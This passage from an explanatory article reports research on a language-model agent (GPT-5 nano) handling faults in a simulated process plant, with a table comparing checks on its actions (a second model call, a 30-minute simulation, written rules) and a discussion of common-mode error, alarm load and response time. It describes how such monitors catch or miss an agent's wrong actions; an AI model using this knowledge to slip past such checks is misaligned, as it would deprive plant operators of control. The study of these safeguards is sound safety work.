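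Diagnoses can also be wrong without triggering an alarm. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, ranked a wrong diagnosis first in five of the 20 scenarios. Larger current models might make fewer errors, but the plant would still have no alarm for the ones they made.

The researchers tested several ways to check an agent's actions before they reached the plant. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop in the first set of tests with GPT-5 nano.

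| Check on the agent's actions | Plant stops |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| Agent without a check | 9 |
| Second call to the same language model | 11 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 |
| Written rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 |

The second call may have made the same errors as the agent, which is known as common-mode error. The simulation had an unrealistic advantage because it used an exact copy of the plant. Each check had only one run per scenario. In a second set of tests, which used a different procedure, the same model had five to seven stops with or without a check. The results show that a check can help, but not which check is best.

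An alarm for every rejected action would be useless. In the first set of tests, the simulation check accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions. The written rules often rejected proposals because procedural steps were missing or out of order. These rejections can be handled like the warnings at the column: the check blocks the action automatically, and engineers receive a regular count of rejections. The human operator gets an alarm only if the agent runs out of acceptable proposals while the plant is still in trouble.

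That alarm may come too late. In four scenarios with a failing condenser, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its safety limits. Without intervention, the plant stopped between 9 and 13 minutes after the first fault. An operator who needs ten minutes to handle an alarm would have little or no time left after the agent had failed, so the automatic shutdown would remain the main protection. The researchers also paused the simulated plant while the agent worked, whereas a real plant would keep running. With the simulation check, GPT-5 nano averaged 167 seconds per decision in the first set of tests, a delay that would further reduce the operator's time.
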